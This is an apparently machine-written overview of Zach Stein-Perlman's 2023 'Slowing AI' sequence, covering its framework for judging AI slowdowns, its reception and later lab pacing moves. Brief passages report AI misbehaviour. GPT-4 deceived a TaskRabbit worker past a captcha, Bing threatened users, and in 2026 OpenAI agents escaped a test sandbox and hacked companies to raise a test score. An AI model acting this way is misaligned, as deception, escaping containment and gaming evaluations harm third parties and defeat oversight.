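# Zach Stein-Perlman's "Slowing AI" Sequence (2023)

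## What the sequence is, where it came from and how it was received

*Slowing AI* is a series of nine posts that Zach Stein-Perlman published in 2023 on LessWrong, an internet forum whose members have argued about the dangers of advanced AI since 2009. The forum calls such a series a "sequence". The series is about how the speed of AI development affects existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently wrecks humanity's prospects. Stein-Perlman expected some ways of slowing AI to be great and others to be harmful, and he wanted a method for telling them apart.

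Stein-Perlman worked at the time at AI Impacts, which also supported the project. AI Impacts is a small research group co-founded by Katja Grace and best known for its surveys of what machine-learning researchers expect from AI. On his profile on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Stein-Perlman lists his field as AI strategy and governance, his home as Berkeley, California, and his work experience as five years at most.

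The posts assume readers know terms such as alignment, which is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Stein-Perlman is concerned about a catastrophe that begins with a very capable system pursuing other aims. In 2023 nobody knew how to reliably align systems much more capable than people, and much of the appeal of slowing down is that it would give alignment researchers more time to find out.

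A leading lab is a company at or near the frontier of AI capability. In *How to think about slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman (2023) counted Google DeepMind, OpenAI "and maybe Anthropic" as leading labs. These companies had made their models stronger largely by increasing training compute, the computation used to train a model. This computation runs on specialized chips that few firms can make, so many proposals for slowing AI start with the chips.

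The alignment tax is the extra time, extra money or lost performance involved in making a particular model safe. If a lab has a powerful model ready in January and needs until April to make it safe, its tax is three months. Whether the lab can make the model safe and still be first depends on its lead time, meaning how far ahead of its rivals it is. A six-month lead is enough, but if the lead is one month, a less careful rival will have a powerful model in February. A lab that slows while its rivals carry on "burns" its lead, and much of the sequence concerns when that is worth doing.

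### Grace's essay and the pause letter

People who feared an AI catastrophe had long avoided the idea of slowing the technology down. Grace (2022) described this habit in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published on December 22. In her part of the field, people widely accepted that one shouldn't actively speed AI up, but they dismissed actively slowing it down without much thought. She found it odd that researchers put huge effort into the very hard problem of designing a safe superhuman machine, yet treated the difficulty of persuading people not to build a dangerous one as a reason to give up. Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should try any particular measure, but she thought "the naive first-pass guess should be a strong 'probably'".

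Grace had spent months collecting objections. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that slowing would mostly hold back the United States and the more careful companies, letting reckless ones develop advanced AI first. He also thought that coordinating the whole world looked very hard, and that a campaign against AI progress would antagonize the AI researchers whose goodwill the safety community needed. Other people had told her that delay would give people only a few more years of life, that faster progress might be smoother and therefore safer, or that regulators would not understand the technology.

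Much of Grace's answer was historical. She argued that societies often hold back valuable technologies. Biologists organized a moratorium on some of their own early work with recombinant DNA. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, though countries never explicitly agreed not to. The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also argued that progress sometimes stalls for no good reason. Alexander Fleming noticed mold's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She concluded that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose. Penicillin is the weakest parallel to AI, because rich companies were already competing to build AI when she wrote. Cloning and the vaccine trials are closer parallels, because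 people who could have gone ahead held off or a regulator stopped them, though the vaccine case also shows how much harm restraint can do.

She suspected that the phrase "slow down AI" made people think of sabotage or an implausible world agreement, and she listed more mundane options: persuading funders and researchers to work on something else, reducing the supply of chips, changing how scientists publish, and getting labs to agree in advance on precautions for defined situations. Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI: Interventions* (2023) includes several of these and credits her.

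The subject reached a much wider public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to Ben West (2023), in *Debate series*, 30,000 people signed, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. West thought the letter unlikely to bring about a pause but credited it with drawing attention to slowing AI as a strategy. The labs did not pause. In October 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Alexander called the request a "watered-down compromise" and said people had signed to support one or another of the positions it sat between. He added that West, who was organizing a debate on the subject, could not find a participant to defend a plain six-month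 pause. Signatories did not have to take a view on when a pause would help most, who should take part, or what would happen when it ended. Stein-Perlman's first posts, which take up those questions, appeared in April 2023.

### The nine posts

The posts came out in two groups, one in the spring and one in mid-September 2023. Stein-Perlman arranged them by priority and quality instead of by date, and graded them himself.

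| Post | Published (2023) | Subject | His grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI: Reading list | April 17 | Earlier research that bears on slowing AI | Important |
| Slowing AI: Foundations | April 17 | The considerations that decide whether slowing helps | Important |
| How to think about slowing AI | September 17 | Short introduction, with verdicts on seven scenarios | Important |
| Cruxes for overhang | September 14 | Whether progress would catch up after a slowdown | Good |
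| Slowing AI: Crunch time | April or May | The period shortly before the most dangerous systems | Good |
| Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation | September 10 | Whether US rules would cost the US its lead | Good |
| Slowing AI: Interventions | April 18 | Possible actions, and who could take them | Bad |
| Stopping dangerous AI: Ideal lab behavior | April or May | What a lab should do | Bad |
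| Stopping dangerous AI: Ideal US behavior | April or May | What the US government should do | Bad |

The three posts Stein-Perlman calls bad are the ones about what people should do. The interventions post opens with a warning that it is "underdeveloped and doesn't have the answers", and he would not vouch for its long list, which he posted mainly as a starting point for brainstorming with people he knew. He introduced the post on labs as an unfinished draft and told readers they were better off with the reading lists. The sequence therefore offers more of a way to judge proposals than a program of action. Even the September introduction, which he recommends to newcomers, sorts outcomes into good and bad but sets aside the question of which ones anyone could bring about, though he calls that question vital.

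### The field in 2023, as the reading list shows it

The sequence opens with a reading list. Stein-Perlman began it by noting that there was hardly any research on whether or how to slow AI progress, so he gathered work on related subjects. Some headings covered kinds of intervention: making the risks clear to labs and researchers, transparency between labs, control of compute, safety standards, regulation, publication practices, and steering effort toward safer kinds of AI. Others covered the options available to each actor, racing between labs, and past cases of people holding a technology back. More research on regulation appeared within months, and in July Stein-Perlman posted about a paper called *Frontier AI Regulation*.

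Outsiders could not read some of the existing work. The interventions post reproduces the list's six entries on actors' levers. One is a draft literature review by Matthijs Maas, and another is "various private collections" of policy ideas, including a database marked as private work in progress. In 2023 much of the thinking on this subject was in unpublished documents that circulated among acquaintances. Stein-Perlman had read about half of the list, and less than half of its section on racing, where he warned that many entries might be irrelevant or bad.

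Racing was also the topic where he saw the largest gaps in understanding. He described two problems as wide open: how labs act when they compete to build powerful AI, and why AI labs and academic researchers have such a strong culture of progress and publishing. Without knowing how a lab reacts when a competitor slows down, nobody can say whether other labs would slow down too or the next one would just take its place. Published research helps the labs that are behind, so publishing affects how long any lead lasts. In a footnote to the interventions post, he wrote that it wasn't obvious why a lab would slow down if, and only if, doing so would make the others slow down too.

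Near the end of the list, Stein-Perlman wrote, "There are no experts on slowing AI", and then named ten people it might help to talk to, including himself and Grace. Several had a narrower specialty, such as Lennart Heim on AI hardware policy and Vael Gates on explaining AI risk to machine-learning researchers. Stein-Perlman added that he expected a small selection bias, because people who choose to write about slowing AI probably like the idea more than most. That caution applies to his own posts too, although several of his verdicts on slowing are negative.

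### Reception

Both forums score each post by adding up readers' votes, giving more weight to those of established members. A score reflects how many regulars saw and liked a post, and is weak evidence of whether the post is right. The EA Forum figure below comes from the index page of *AI Pause Debate (2023)*. The other figures come from LessWrong's topic index, *Slowing Down AI*, from Stein-Perlman's author page and from the posts themselves.

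| Post | Forum | Points | Comments | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's essay | LessWrong | 558 | 182 | June 2026 |
| Reading list | LessWrong | 47 | 3 | June 2026 |
| Foundations | LessWrong | 45 | 11 | June 2026 |
| Cruxes on US lead | LessWrong | 26 | 3 | June 2026 |
| How to think about slowing AI | LessWrong | 14 | 2 | Spring 2024 |
| How to think about slowing AI | EA Forum | 74 | 9 | August 2026 |
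| Cruxes for overhang | LessWrong | 12 | 5 | Spring 2024 |
| Interventions | LessWrong | 19 | 0 | Undated |
| Ideal lab behavior | LessWrong | 8 | 0 | Undated |

On LessWrong, Grace's essay has about twelve times as many points as the reading list, the highest-scoring of the sequence's posts in the table. Stein-Perlman drew a larger audience with other material, such as his short February 2023 post on public support for regulating AI, which has 114 points in the same June 2026 index. Reference works probably attract fewer votes than essays with a thesis, and Stein-Perlman had labeled his as incomplete.

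The readers who did respond were often appreciative. One thanked Stein-Perlman for a reading list free of personal opinions and brief, and proposed adding Dan Hendrycks's agenda for research that improves safety without making AI more capable. Stein-Perlman replied that he had barely touched the list since April and would update it soon. Another reader suggested that, alongside any regulation, professional disapproval within universities could discourage risky research. In August 2023 a commenter in *Am I taking crazy pills?*, an EA Forum thread about why effective altruists weren't campaigning for a pause, called the sequence the best collection of resources on slowing AI they knew of, though still in progress.

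The largest audience for any of the posts probably came through the EA Forum's AI Pause Debate Week. West, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, recruited eleven participants, two of them anonymous, and opened the event on September 16, 2023 with three posts. Everyone involved thought AI dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether one was possible and whether it would help. Stein-Perlman contributed "How to think about slowing AI" on the second day. It has 74 points, which is about average for the event. Nora Belrose's essay arguing that a pause would backfire has 141 points and 167 comments, and Holly Elmore's case for taking the issue to the public has 263 points. Alexander thought the participants had hardly engaged with one another, and that most had "posted their manifesto and went home". Few people commented on Stein-Perlman's post, and most of them disagreed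 with him. Some doubted that he could tell when the crucial period had begun, and a reader of the LessWrong copy objected at length that he had left out politics.

Alexander's summary of the debate contains the clearest acknowledgment of Stein-Perlman's thinking. It sorts the proposals into types, including the "surgical pause", in which the leading labs wait until just before dangerous AI arrives and then use their lead to work on safety. Alexander wrote that he had tried to include in that section some good points by Stein-Perlman about what makes a pause better or worse. He credited these as points made in the discussion and did not cite the sequence as their source.

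Later writers have referred back to Grace. In *The AGI Awakeness valley of doom and three pathways to slowing* (July 2025), a LessWrong member who posts as GideonF wrote that slowing AI had become a far more popular position in the community since her "seminal piece". According to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a more recent EA Forum post, people have argued at length about whether to slow down but have given little attention to how. The posts in which Stein-Perlman tried to address how are his weakest, and the rewriting he hoped for has not supplied what they lack. In August 2026 the post on ideal lab behavior, the first of the two titled *Stopping dangerous AI* (2023), was still marked as an unfinished draft.

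By then he had long since turned his attention to the companies. Eleven days after the debate post he wrote about responsible scaling policies, in which a lab states what safeguards it will adopt as its models become more capable, and over the winter he posted about OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety work. In 2024 he launched AI Lab Watch, a website that scored leading labs on their safety practices. *All of Zach Stein-Perlman's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong's running record of his comments, shows that he was still examining the companies' policies closely in 2025. He judged them "mostly toothless", but when another member objected that he had been unfair to the thresholds in xAI's draft, he conceded most of the point. He thought safety at Google DeepMind and Anthropic was limited by whether the leadership would agree to even moderately costly measures, more than by a lack of good plans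 from the safety teams.

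## How the sequence breaks "slowing AI" into questions

Stein-Perlman's central claim in the foundations post is that "slowing AI" covers several different things. A law that delays dangerous AI by a year might also put less careful companies in the lead, or let several new competitors reach the frontier. He thinks side effects like these sometimes matter more than the delay. On the index page of *Slowing AI*, he writes that the phrase is often "a bad conceptual handle for the true goal". He wants extra time shortly before dangerous AI arrives, slower progress on risky systems in particular, and various side benefits.

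Stein-Perlman thinks that labs go too fast by default, for four reasons. People at the labs underestimate or misunderstand the risk. A catastrophe would fall on everyone, so a lab that risks causing one bears only a small part of the harm. Researchers have a culture of making progress and publishing it. Labs also seem to race, speeding up when they have competitors. The remedy depends on the cause. Better evidence of danger may sway a lab that underestimates the risk, but not one that understands it and expects a rival to go ahead anyway.

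### The 22 variables

The core of the foundations post is a list of 22 variables that a measure might change, for better or worse. Stein-Perlman numbers the variables but doesn't group them. They fall roughly into five groups.

| Group | What it includes | Bearing on slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Slower progress overall; more time near the end; how quickly labs could scale up compute | In favor, unless progress speeds up again afterward |
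| Who leads | Whether safer labs slow more than others; multipolarity; who influences AI; relations between the West and China; how well people use powerful AI | Against measures that mainly hold back the present leaders |
| Attitudes and coordination | Awareness of risk; labs' ability to coordinate; governments' attitudes; how labs and others regard the safety community | Awareness and coordination help, but slowing may or may not produce them |
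| Safety work | Technical research; strategy and governance; paying the alignment tax; labs' security and internal practices; safer designs; a focus on risky AI; careful deployment; building the field | In favor, especially near the end |
| Other risks | Misuse of AI; dangers unrelated to AI | Against |

Much of the case for slowing depends on the idea of "crunch time". In the foundations post, Stein-Perlman used the term loosely for periods when powerful models exist, people see the situation clearly and there are opportunities to act. In *How to think about slowing AI*, it means the time shortly before labs deploy critical systems. A critical system is one that would cause an existential catastrophe if misaligned, or that could, if aligned, carry out a "pivotal act", one that decisively prevents such a catastrophe. He concedes that this definition is a simplification, since the abilities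 needed to cause a catastrophe and to prevent one are not identical, and both depend on the world into which a lab releases the system.

In *Slowing AI*'s post on crunch time, Stein-Perlman lists what changes as that period approaches. Safety researchers have stronger models to help them and a better idea of what the dangerous ones will look like. Governments are taking notice. A lab can take on the alignment tax for a critical model only once the model exists. But more people are competing for influence, and the world may be changing very fast. He cautiously concludes that time is, roughly speaking, more valuable then, but how much more is unclear even for a single goal such as safety research. Gaining time now mostly doesn't use up time later, since a policy that slows AI today makes similar policies more likely in the future. Lead time is an exception because a lab can use it only once.

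The variables about who leads depend on differential slowing, or slowing some actors or kinds of AI more than others. Stein-Perlman sees a negligible downside if every dangerous project slows equally. If the careful labs slow most, less careful ones may build the critical systems. If the leaders slow most, multipolarity rises, meaning more labs are near the frontier with smaller gaps between them. That makes it harder for leaders to slow down later and for labs to agree on anything. Even a delay that affects everyone equally can change who leads, because new companies have more time to appear. He counts this against delay because he thinks the current set of leaders is better than a random set would be.

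His views on attitudes and coordination are less settled. A lab that wouldn't slow down alone might still prefer that everyone slow down, as in a prisoner's dilemma, so anything that helps labs act together is valuable. Extra time gives researchers a chance to demonstrate dangers, but predictions of doom may also go unfulfilled in that time. Advocates who warn governments about AI may persuade them that it is powerful but not that it is dangerous.

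But waiting also gives people longer to misuse weaker AI, and leaves more time for great-power war or some other dangerous technology to do harm before powerful AI could help. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives much more weight to the harms of waiting. He considers only the interests of people already alive and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. On this view, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Yet under many of his assumptions, the best course is to advance quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which is close to Stein-Perlman's preference for gaining time near the end.

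### Frames

The foundations post also contains eleven "frames". In *Framing AI strategy*, published that February, Stein-Perlman (2023) defined a frame as "a conceptual orientation that makes salient some aspects of an issue". He offers frames for readers to try, without endorsing all of them, and judges them by whether they are useful. Three of the eleven show how much the choice of frame affects what a researcher would do next.

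Someone who adopts the frame "extend crunch time" studies the last stretch before critical systems. They ask what would make labs stop at that point and why a month then is worth more than a month now. Much of the practical work is preparing for a slowdown that nobody is asking for yet.

Under "slow risky AI", researchers have to find out which systems are dangerous. Stein-Perlman guessed in September 2023 that almost everything was safe except large language models, some biological and chemical AI, and some reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Useful research would produce standards that stop dangerous work but barely affect medical imaging or image generation. Researchers would also study whether labs barred from one kind of project would move to a safer one.

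A different goal is to "prevent risky AI from being trained". If nobody ever trains a dangerous system, the catastrophe Stein-Perlman fears cannot happen, however fast the rest of AI advances. Researchers would then need to work out how to identify and stop every dangerous training run. Partial success is worth less than under "slow risky AI", because one missed run could cause the catastrophe. A reader asked how anyone could monitor every concentration of researchers without a world dictatorship. Stein-Perlman largely agreed that this was a problem, but suggested that a stable system for tracking hardware and auditing large training runs might be possible.

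### Four variables instead of 22

Nobody can easily hold 22 considerations in mind while judging a proposal. For the Pause Debate, Stein-Perlman reduced them to four that he considered crucial:

- The time until labs deploy critical systems, which gives researchers and governments longer to prepare.
- The length of crunch time, which matters separately because a measure can lengthen the total and shorten this part of it.
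- The safety of the labs that develop critical systems. It rises if labs become more careful, or if careless labs slow more than careful ones.
- The propensity of labs to coordinate instead of racing, which is probably higher if the leaders are few, trust one another and are in the same country or in allied ones.

Stein-Perlman assumes that safety is hard enough that small changes in any of these variables matter a great deal. He also assumes that powerful AI will arrive eventually and that safety mostly means making it likelier to be aligned. He acknowledges in a footnote that faster progress is better if other threats come first, but he sets the point aside. This removes the one group of variables that counts against delay itself. A measure can therefore fail the four-variable test for using up a lead or adding competitors, but not for the harm people suffer during the delay.

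### Levers, and one example worked through

The interventions post of *Slowing AI* supplies things to test. Some of its levers work on the labs' own wishes, for instance by making safety more prestigious or letting labs verify one another's conduct. The largest block consists of ways to restrict what labs need:

- Compute: governments could track chips and license large training runs, limit chip production or exports, or reduce investment in labs. Somebody could also buy up chips to raise the price.
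- Data: privacy or copyright law could keep companies from training on private material.
- Ideas: labs could publish less, or a journal could certify a result and record who found it first without revealing the details. Grace, who suggested this, cited the physicist Leo Szilárd's efforts to keep nuclear research from helping Germany in the 1940s.
- Talent: researchers could choose less dangerous projects or avoid leading labs.
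- Research tools: somebody could make it harder to deploy AI that automates AI research.

As Stein-Perlman notes in another of his frames, small cuts to these inputs cause only short delays because the inputs grow so fast. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, halving a lab's training compute sets it back about five months.

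Later proposals restrict how labs may use their inputs. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, describes how the government could require companies to devote set shares of their compute to serving customers and to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the project's example shares as 70 and 25 percent, which would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The project also describes an option to make labs do their AI research with models nine months out of date, whereas Stein-Perlman wrote only one line about research tools.

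Stein-Perlman writes that slowing the leading labs is roughly necessary and sufficient for slowing AI. A good measure therefore has to slow the leaders without letting the labs behind them catch up. In a footnote to the crunch time post, he compares three measures on this point: temporarily banning training runs above 10^25 operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training), raising the price of compute, and reducing the spread of ideas, for example through less publication. In the table below, the row on which labs slow most is his, and the other rows apply his four variables.

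| | Temporary ban above 10^25 | Higher price of compute | Less publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows most | Leading labs | All labs, roughly alike | Labs behind the leaders |
| Time until critical systems | Somewhat longer | Longer | Longer |
| Crunch time | Perhaps shorter, if labs scale up fast once the ban ends | Longer if the price stays high | Longer if the practice lasts |
| Safety of the labs that build them | Lower, if today's leaders are the careful ones | Little change | Higher, if today's leaders are the careful ones |
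| Coordination | Harder, with more labs near the frontier | Little change | Easier, with fewer labs near the frontier |

A ban of this kind restricts a lab more the further above the limit it would otherwise go. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training compute was about twice the limit, so when Stein-Perlman wrote, the ban would have kept OpenAI from repeating its latest training run while smaller labs grew toward the limit. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 models at or above 10^25, including some from Huawei, ByteDance and the French company Mistral. The ban would then have affected far more companies, but unequally. Mistral Large was about 10 percent over the limit, or three weeks' growth at the fivefold rate. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was about 50 times over it, or more than two years' growth.

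xAI is awkward for the table's row on safety too. As Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) records, the first model estimated to exceed 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Stein-Perlman had not counted xAI among the leading labs in 2023. The leaders changed without any slowdown, and a measure that protects whoever is ahead improves safety only if those labs are the careful ones.

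The claim that more expensive compute slows all labs about equally looks doubtful. The Information, reporting on a later bidding war for AI chips, described spending billions on compute as business as usual for frontier labs, while the cost could wipe out the earnings of startups and independent developers. Most such startups were never going to build a critical system, so this is weak evidence about the labs just behind the leaders, but it does suggest that higher prices hold back poorer companies more. High prices may also lead manufacturers to make more chips, so buying up chips to slow AI could leave labs with more compute later, perhaps during crunch time. Stein-Perlman mentions this effect on supply but does not estimate its size.

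The effect of publishing less research depends on how much lagging labs rely on the leaders' ideas. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's discoveries. In its scenario, the follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that halts completely. Fitting the model to those figures implies that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from absorbed ideas, and the follower takes longer to catch up if fewer ideas reach it. The six- and twelve-month figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, so the 81 percent is only as reliable as those judgments.

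There is little direct evidence. Epoch AI reasoned that companies able to learn from frontier labs should need fewer experiments and could put more of their research compute into final training runs. It found that pattern at the Chinese lab MiniMax but not at another, Z.ai, and called the evidence inconclusive. Besides publishing ideas, labs reveal them when they deploy models, and some leak by accident.

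### Signs without sizes

Stein-Perlman's test gives the direction of each effect but not its size. Direction may be enough to evaluate publishing less, since every entry in the table is favorable if the leaders are careful. The ban causes some delay but may do worse on the other three variables, so evaluating it requires knowing how many months of delay would make up for a lost lead. Stein-Perlman decides such cases by judgment.

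Sometimes whether slowing AI raises or lowers risk depends on the size of its effects. In the paper on risk ceilings, Gan separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which builds up with each gain in capability. Slower progress spreads the same gains over more months, so it adds exposure to existing models and reduces total risk only if safety researchers use the extra months well enough to outweigh that exposure. Stein-Perlman concludes that slowing helps because it gives safety research more time, while Gan's answer depends on how productive that research is, which nobody has measured.

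In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as his monthly limit allows unless safety research reduced the danger. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving of the danger takes 2.9 months, so reaching the limit takes at least 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months before a rival could overtake it. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he supposes, no policy can meet both the limit and the deadline. He fitted these numbers to the AI Futures Project's guesses, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. They help identify which unknowns matter most, but they aren't a basis for deciding how long a government should delay.

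The variables also overlap, as Stein-Perlman says, and he suggests that a tree or graph might suit them better than a list. An extra month of crunch time is also a month of delay, a month of safety research and a month to put toward the alignment tax, so adding up the points in favor would count the same month four times.

David Manheim, who had commented on a draft, objected to judging end states apart from how anyone would reach them. He argued that in politics, the way people pursue a goal determines what they end up with. Stein-Perlman agreed that thinking about end states is insufficient but called it a necessary first step because it brings out real disagreements. His answer is fair for an imaginary slowdown that affects everyone equally, but it works less well for the ban on large training runs. The ban's effect depends on how long it lasts and what replaces it, both of which its negotiators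 would decide.

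## Labs slowing down by their own choice

Four of the seven scenarios in *How to think about slowing AI* involve no government. In one, every dangerous project slows by the same amount. In the other three, leading labs hold themselves back.

| Scenario | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous AI slows uniformly | Great | More time overall and a longer crunch time |
| One safety-conscious leading lab slows now | Bad | Less careful labs build the critical systems |
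| All leading labs slow now | Bad | They use up their lead, so they can't lengthen crunch time later |
| All leading labs slow during crunch time | Great | A longer crunch time |

Stein-Perlman calls uniform slowing "magic" because nobody could bring it about, and he compares other kinds of slowing with it. He thinks a lab that pauses alone hardly delays dangerous AI, because its rivals carry on. In his view, the lab mainly falls behind, so its safety practices stop mattering and it loses the chance to slow down later, while at the frontier.

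A lab that pauses can lose lead time it later needs for safety work. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its nearest rival, pauses for four months, and then resumes progress at its old rate. Its lead is now two months. If it later builds a critical system that takes three months to make safe, the rival will have its own system a month before the lab finishes. The original lead would have been long enough. The same problem arises if a group of leading labs pauses together while the labs behind them keep going.

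The loss could be smaller. In *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman contrasts this model with one in which a lab that pauses later catches up to where it would have been without the pause. He thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but doesn't know where. The rival may also slow down when the leader does, since labs learn from one another's research. With the figures in Gan's model, where a follower makes most of its progress by learning from other labs' research, a four-month pause would leave the leader about three months ahead instead of two.

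The last two scenarios in the table differ only in their timing. Stein-Perlman would have the leading labs keep slowing during crunch time until waiting is as risky as going ahead, and then deploy. His advice to save the lead until crunch time assumes that labs can tell when it starts and that a month is worth much more then than earlier.

### Saving time for the end

The crunch time post in *Slowing AI* also lists the benefits of extra time. More time allows more safety research, lets the field grow, and gives labs and governments a chance to see the risks more accurately and act on what they believe. Stein-Perlman notes that many advantages of extra time near the end depend on people realizing that the end is near. By then, greater awareness of risk could make slowing easier, but stronger commercial incentives could make it harder.

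Using up a lead is one way that gaining time now can mean losing time later. Another is that labs that agreed to spend less on compute might raise their spending faster afterward. Advocates have a similar choice between pressing labs to slow down today and helping them prepare to slow down later.

Stein-Perlman's unfinished post on ideal lab behavior describes what a lab could do in the meantime. It could publish less research on dangerous systems, protect its work from theft, and release models slowly with limits on access. These steps help preserve the lead by keeping ideas from rivals. The lab could also promise in advance to slow down near the end, or not to compete then. To make such promises credible, it would need to be selectively transparent, for instance by letting a rival check its conduct without seeing its research. Agreements to share the benefits of powerful AI would make winning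 the race less important.

In 2023 Stein-Perlman thought that DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were already withholding some dangerous research. He also considered OpenAI's "stop-and-assist" clause a first step toward coordination. In that clause, OpenAI promised that if a careful project came close to building very powerful AI, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead.

### Recognizing crunch time

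A lab can keep a promise to slow down near the end only if it can tell when the end is near. On the EA Forum, one reader asked Stein-Perlman for criteria that labs had not yet met but very probably would before building dangerous systems. Another thought crunch time had already begun and asked which of his predictors had not yet triggered. He replied that by "crunch time" he meant a period when alignment research is much more productive, and that it didn't seem to have arrived. In a footnote, he had predicted that people could see it coming about a year ahead by noticing models with nearly dangerous capabilities, but he did not say which capabilities.

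In *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, Lukas Gloor (2023) had already made a detailed case for acting early. Gloor argued that May 2023 might already fit Stein-Perlman's looser description of crunch time, including its "almost-scary models". ChatGPT had made policymakers willing to listen, and their interest could fade. Some researchers could describe specifically how systems like GPT-4 might lead to much more powerful ones, and Gloor saw no reason to expect complete clarity before it was too late. Gloor's examples of scary models were Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users, and GPT-4, which had deceived a TaskRabbit worker to get past a captcha.

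Gloor thought that slowing too late was irrecoverably bad, while slowing too early might still be fine. He also argued that labs can't stay in crunch time indefinitely, because algorithms keep improving even if nobody trains a larger model, so labs that want more time in that period have to start slowing before the danger is obvious. Grace makes a similar argument in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding stopping AI too much, since people are unlikely to forget about something so useful.

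The argument from this asymmetry is more convincing for rules that apply to every lab than for a lab acting alone, which may never recover a lead it gives up too early. Gloor was defending legal limits on training compute. He accepted that these limits would make the frontier more competitive, but thought the cost of compute would make it harder for new companies to catch up than people claimed.

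The evidence so far supports Stein-Perlman on timing. More than three years after Gloor wrote, no lab has deployed a critical system, so a lab that used up its lead in 2023 would have acted too early. It is less clear whether alignment research becomes much more productive shortly before critical systems are deployed. Gloor expected AI to speed up the easier parts of the work but not the hardest, because people who can't solve a problem themselves have trouble judging an AI's solution.

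Manheim's objection, that the way people pursue a goal shapes what they end up with, also applies to the two joint slowdowns. Labs that have raced for years may not trust one another enough to stop at crunch time. Stein-Perlman notes that coordination may make later coordination easier, but when he judges whether leading labs should slow down now, he counts only the lead they would lose. A short joint slowdown in which labs gave up little of their lead could be worthwhile as practice.

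*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* defines "critical windows" as ranges of capability close to a danger but short of it, where preparation does the most good. Different dangers, such as misaligned AI and mass unemployment, may have different windows, and people may not know when they are in one. The paper therefore proposes starting to slow down before the window, continuing through it and adjusting the strength as evidence comes in. A six-month pause that ended before the window would add no time inside it. The main method is to limit the compute that companies use for research.

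Stein-Perlman would agree about the short pause. But he wants the leading labs to save their lead for one late slowdown. This plan begins earlier and lets capabilities keep rising slowly, with labs moving up to the next level when preparation at the current one stops yielding much. According to the proposal, staying in a window without doing useful work also raises risk, because thieves have longer to steal the models. Limits on each company would mostly restrict the leaders and let followers catch up, so the plan does not avoid using up the leaders' advantage.

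According to the proposal, a full pause could still be right under certain conditions, including that there are no good warning signs and that preparation near the danger isn't much more useful than earlier preparation. Gloor and some of the EA Forum readers believed roughly that, which helps explain why they wanted to slow down at once.

### What the labs did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach at one of those companies, Hugging Face, forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

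A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading labs published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". As Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Stein-Perlman had recommended similar preparation. OpenAI's response, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026), placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

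In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for labs to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, he outlined a law to enforce this (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He proposed that a much stronger new model should not be used to help build later ones for an initial 60 to 90 days, and that a government agency should be able to extend the wait. He still rejected a pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

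Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this absurdly short. He supposed that six more generations of models would take AI beyond Anthropic's control, and calculated that waiting 14 days for each one would postpone that by 84 days. On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about 12 to 18 months.

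Both figures assume that progress stops during each wait, which Häggström knew overstates the slowdown. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). At that rate, a lab that gave up all AI assistance for 14 days would lose about a week of progress. Anthropic would lose less, because it gives up only its newest model. The loss would grow as AI took over more of the research.

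In its other, larger delay, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If we assume Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay could halve its lead.

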